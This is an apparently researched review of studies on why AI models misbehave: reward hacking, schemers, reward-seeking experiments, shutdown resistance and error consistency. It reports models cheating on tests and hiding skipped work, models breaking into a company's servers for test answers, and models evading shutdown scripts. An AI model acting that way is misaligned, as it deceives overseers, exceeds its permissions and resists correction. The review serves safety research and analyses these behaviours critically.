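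They apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and only an incorrect program can pass it. An agent that wants to write a correct program passes nine tests, while one that wants reward passes all ten. A *schemer*, which wants power for some later purpose and expects developers to release a high-scoring model, also passes all ten. An agent with a bundle of narrow habits, such as making every test pass and adding comments that raise the second model's score, can do so too. Training therefore favours all three of these agents over the one the developers intended, and the scores don't show which of the three it has produced.

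Agents with different motivations may behave differently later. Suppose developers credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to retrain it. One that wants to keep its influence has a reason to refuse, and one driven by a bundle of habits may do either.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour general motives, because narrow habits help little with unfamiliar tasks. But training can't reward behaviour the model never produces, so real models often stay closer to what they learned from text. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the theory leaves out how an AI system's motives might change if it reflected on them.

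### Overselling, cheating and verbal tics

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes many faults that look like attempts to get a good mark. Most of his evidence comes from leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to do hard tasks on their own. The models stopped early, played down problems and, on very difficult tasks, quite often cheated without making this clear. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a piece of published research, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

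Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The models tended to skip the harder parts of a job, where it was difficult to tell at a glance whether the work had been done. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often replied that it was a known limitation or that they had no time, although nobody had set a time limit. They responded much more readily when a human user only hinted that something was missing. This difference suggests that the behaviour depends on who is checking, which a simple reflex would not explain.

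However, when Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A model set on deceiving him would have kept claiming that it had, and one that had honestly misjudged the job would have had less to admit. Greenblatt doubts that one coherent goal lies behind the behaviour, and suspects a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training.

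One argument for treating some bad behaviour as reflex, rather than as pursuit of a goal, is that it continues after a user objects. Many models have verbal habits that users find irritating, such as assuring the reader of their own honesty. A user can explain that a phrase has the opposite of its intended effect, and the model can explain why the user is right, then use the phrase again in the next paragraph. If it were trying to please this user, or a grader who could see the complaint, it should have stopped. Overselling can persist in the same way. Training probably rewarded these habits so uniformly that the model never had to work out whether they suited a particular reader.

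A reflex can't explain everything models do, though. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test of the models' computer-security skills. They combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. No fixed routine learned in training could have done this, because the models had to find a way into a particular company's systems.

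A model can behave very differently in tests and in ordinary use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recorded a higher rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. Yet some people who use Sol daily to discuss software design say they have never seen it cheat. One explanation is that a model tries to get a high score when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a defined environment and a score, and otherwise behaves more like a helpful colleague. Some users have noticed that a model given a running score finds tricks to raise it, but uses better judgement when given the same criteria as general guidance.

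These are personal impressions, and software-design discussions offer few opportunities to cheat. Graded exercises also tend to be long jobs that a model does alone, while a person in a conversation corrects it every few minutes. Greenblatt expects fewer problems in closely supervised work. To test whether the grading or the lack of supervision explains the difference, researchers could give models the same jobs with and without a visible score, and with and without frequent human comments. If the score changes models' behaviour even when supervision is the same, then the fact that a job looks like a graded exercise is part of the cause.

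### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks high scores from its grader should behave differently when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

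Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. A reflex to finish tasks would have produced similar figures in both conditions. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises when it thought the leadership wanted the task finished.

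The test depends on the grader and the leadership wanting different things. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues gave models documents about only one authority's preferences, and the models inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

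This is the best evidence here that a model can pursue marks flexibly, but the experiments cover only coding tasks and a version of o3 without safety training. The invented documents may also have favoured one side without anyone noticing. And the experiments can't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A smaller experiment separates ordinary overconfidence from the effect of reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small models do tasks and grade their own work from 0 to 1. When training rewarded the quality of the work and ignored the grades, the models still overrated their summaries of news articles by about 0.55. They had no incentive to do this, which suggests a simple mistake. When the grade was itself the reward, they overrated their summaries by about 0.92,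 and one model gave itself nearly full marks for summaries that deserved about 0.05. Even this need not be flexible pursuit of reward, because full marks always earned a high reward, so a fixed habit of giving them would have worked just as well.

### Models that resist shutdown

Some models get round attempts to shut them down, which could suggest that they want to survive. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, had models work through a series of simple problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the machine down. Some models evaded the script and carried on.

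The models may have treated finishing the problems as more important than allowing the shutdown. If so, clearer instructions should reduce the resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. A model whose goal was survival would have had no reason to stop, unless it was hiding that goal.

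Clarifying the instructions worked better on some models than on others. Palisade's first report, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, tested increasingly firm instructions. The firmest said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but it did not disappear in OpenAI's models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Resistance varied greatly between models and depended on how clear the instruction was. The instruction was placed either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Oddly, models followed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which a wish to survive would not explain.

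*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. The behaviour that remains after a clear instruction could come from a strong goal of finishing or a reflex to ask for the next problem. A further test would tell the model that another machine will finish the job. A model whose goal is to get the job done should then accept shutdown, while one with a reflex should still ask for the next problem. A model whose goal is to survive should resist even if no work is left.

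### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model makes the same error every time, it is tempting to infer that it has the wrong goal. If its errors vary from one attempt to the next, it looks merely unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. They called variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*.

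Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each. These included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI system should behave. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more inconsistent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

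Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but there was a weak opposite trend on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. A model that has the right objective but pursues it unreliably is close to what this report has called a poor optimiser.

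They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That doesn't follow from the measure alone. Suppose we score a software test as 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, made up of 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so 90 per cent of its error counts as inconsistency. For a model that passes one time in ten, the share is only 10 per cent. A very capable model that rarely fails can therefore have a high share.

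*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection and points out that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the result may reflect the questions rather than the models.

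Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, argues that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is right if the schemer acts on its goal during the test, but a schemer that answered test questions correctly would show no error. Consistent error also doesn't imply a wrong goal. A verbal tic is consistent and may have no goal behind it, and the overworked student consistently chose the wrong way to become useful. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the circumstances as well as repeat the question.

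### Looking for a goal from outside and inside

All these tests infer a goal from behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behaviour can reveal a goal as an objective fact. They criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues that goal. If a mouse keeps moving towards cheese, we could describe its goal as getting that piece of cheese, getting any cheese or ending its hunger. If two mice compete for cheese and one walks away, it may still want the cheese but be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

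Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, and the mouse may have learned to look only for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

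They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model of agents fits the system. Their experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because the tasks were artificial and the program was given only the networks' weights, not their activity while they worked. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. Their examples of mice are more persuasive, because they show that an observer must specify which changes in circumstances matter before asking what the mouse wants.

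Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has looked at activity inside working models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal patterns that distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder. When they weakened this model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

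The intervention is stronger evidence than the patterns alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But reward might also fall if the intervention disrupted the model's work, so a useful comparison would be an equally large change to something unrelated. Even a successful comparison would not show that the grader's approval is the model's final goal, because a model could represent that approval while pursuing another goal, just as a student who wants to learn also thinks about the examiner.

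### What to correct, and whether competence makes it worse

If a model has misunderstood the job, clearer instructions or better information should help. If its errors are inconsistent, trying again or averaging several answers may be enough. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is of little use for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting someone's files.

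Explaining a reflex to the model usually doesn't stop it, so developers have to retrain the model or change whatever triggers the reflex, perhaps by removing a visible score. A wrong goal is harder to correct. Suppose a model wants high marks, and developers penalise it whenever they catch it cheating. It may learn only which kinds of cheating they catch. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that a model could pass behavioural tests in this way while its motives stay the same.

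Some unwanted goals may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which is not an especially noble motive but causes little trouble when people have enough to eat. Such a goal becomes dangerous if the model's best way to achieve it is to escape its developers' control. If a model wants a high score, its developers could give it one whether or not it cheats. This would not work if the desire grew with each reward, or if the model wanted something its developers could not safely provide.

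Greater competence can make both wrong goals and mistakes more dangerous. A model with a harmful goal gets better at reaching it. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, and a reflex should do no more harm than before, but the shutdown experiments show how a mistake can become more harmful. A model that wrongly puts its task before an instruction to allow shutdown does more harm if it is good at disabling scripts. Greater competence helps only if the model's understanding of what people want improves along with its technical skill.

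Reflexes can also do more damage in more capable systems, because people give those systems more work and more authority. Suppose a model deletes the wrong files by reflex in one job out of 1,000, and a company uses it for 1,000 jobs a month. That is about one incident a month. If a better model does this in only one job out of 10,000, but the company gives it 100,000 jobs a month, there will be about ten incidents a month.

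A wrong goal does not always become more dangerous as a model becomes more capable, either. A model whose goal is high marks may do better and more honest work as its abilities improve, provided its grader can recognise such work. The danger grows when the model can fool the grader or take control of it. More training could also turn a harmless reflex into a more flexible pursuit of marks. The growing difference between the early and late versions of o3 is consistent with this, although the experiment did not track any particular reflex.

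The claim is therefore true only if the model's authority stays the same, its understanding of instructions improves along with its other skills, and its goal conflicts with what people want. Developers can rarely count on all three conditions. Clearer instructions are the easiest correction, so it makes sense to try them first. If the fault disappears, the developers should examine work that the model has no reason to think anyone will check, because a model that wants high marks would also have improved on work it expected to be checked.
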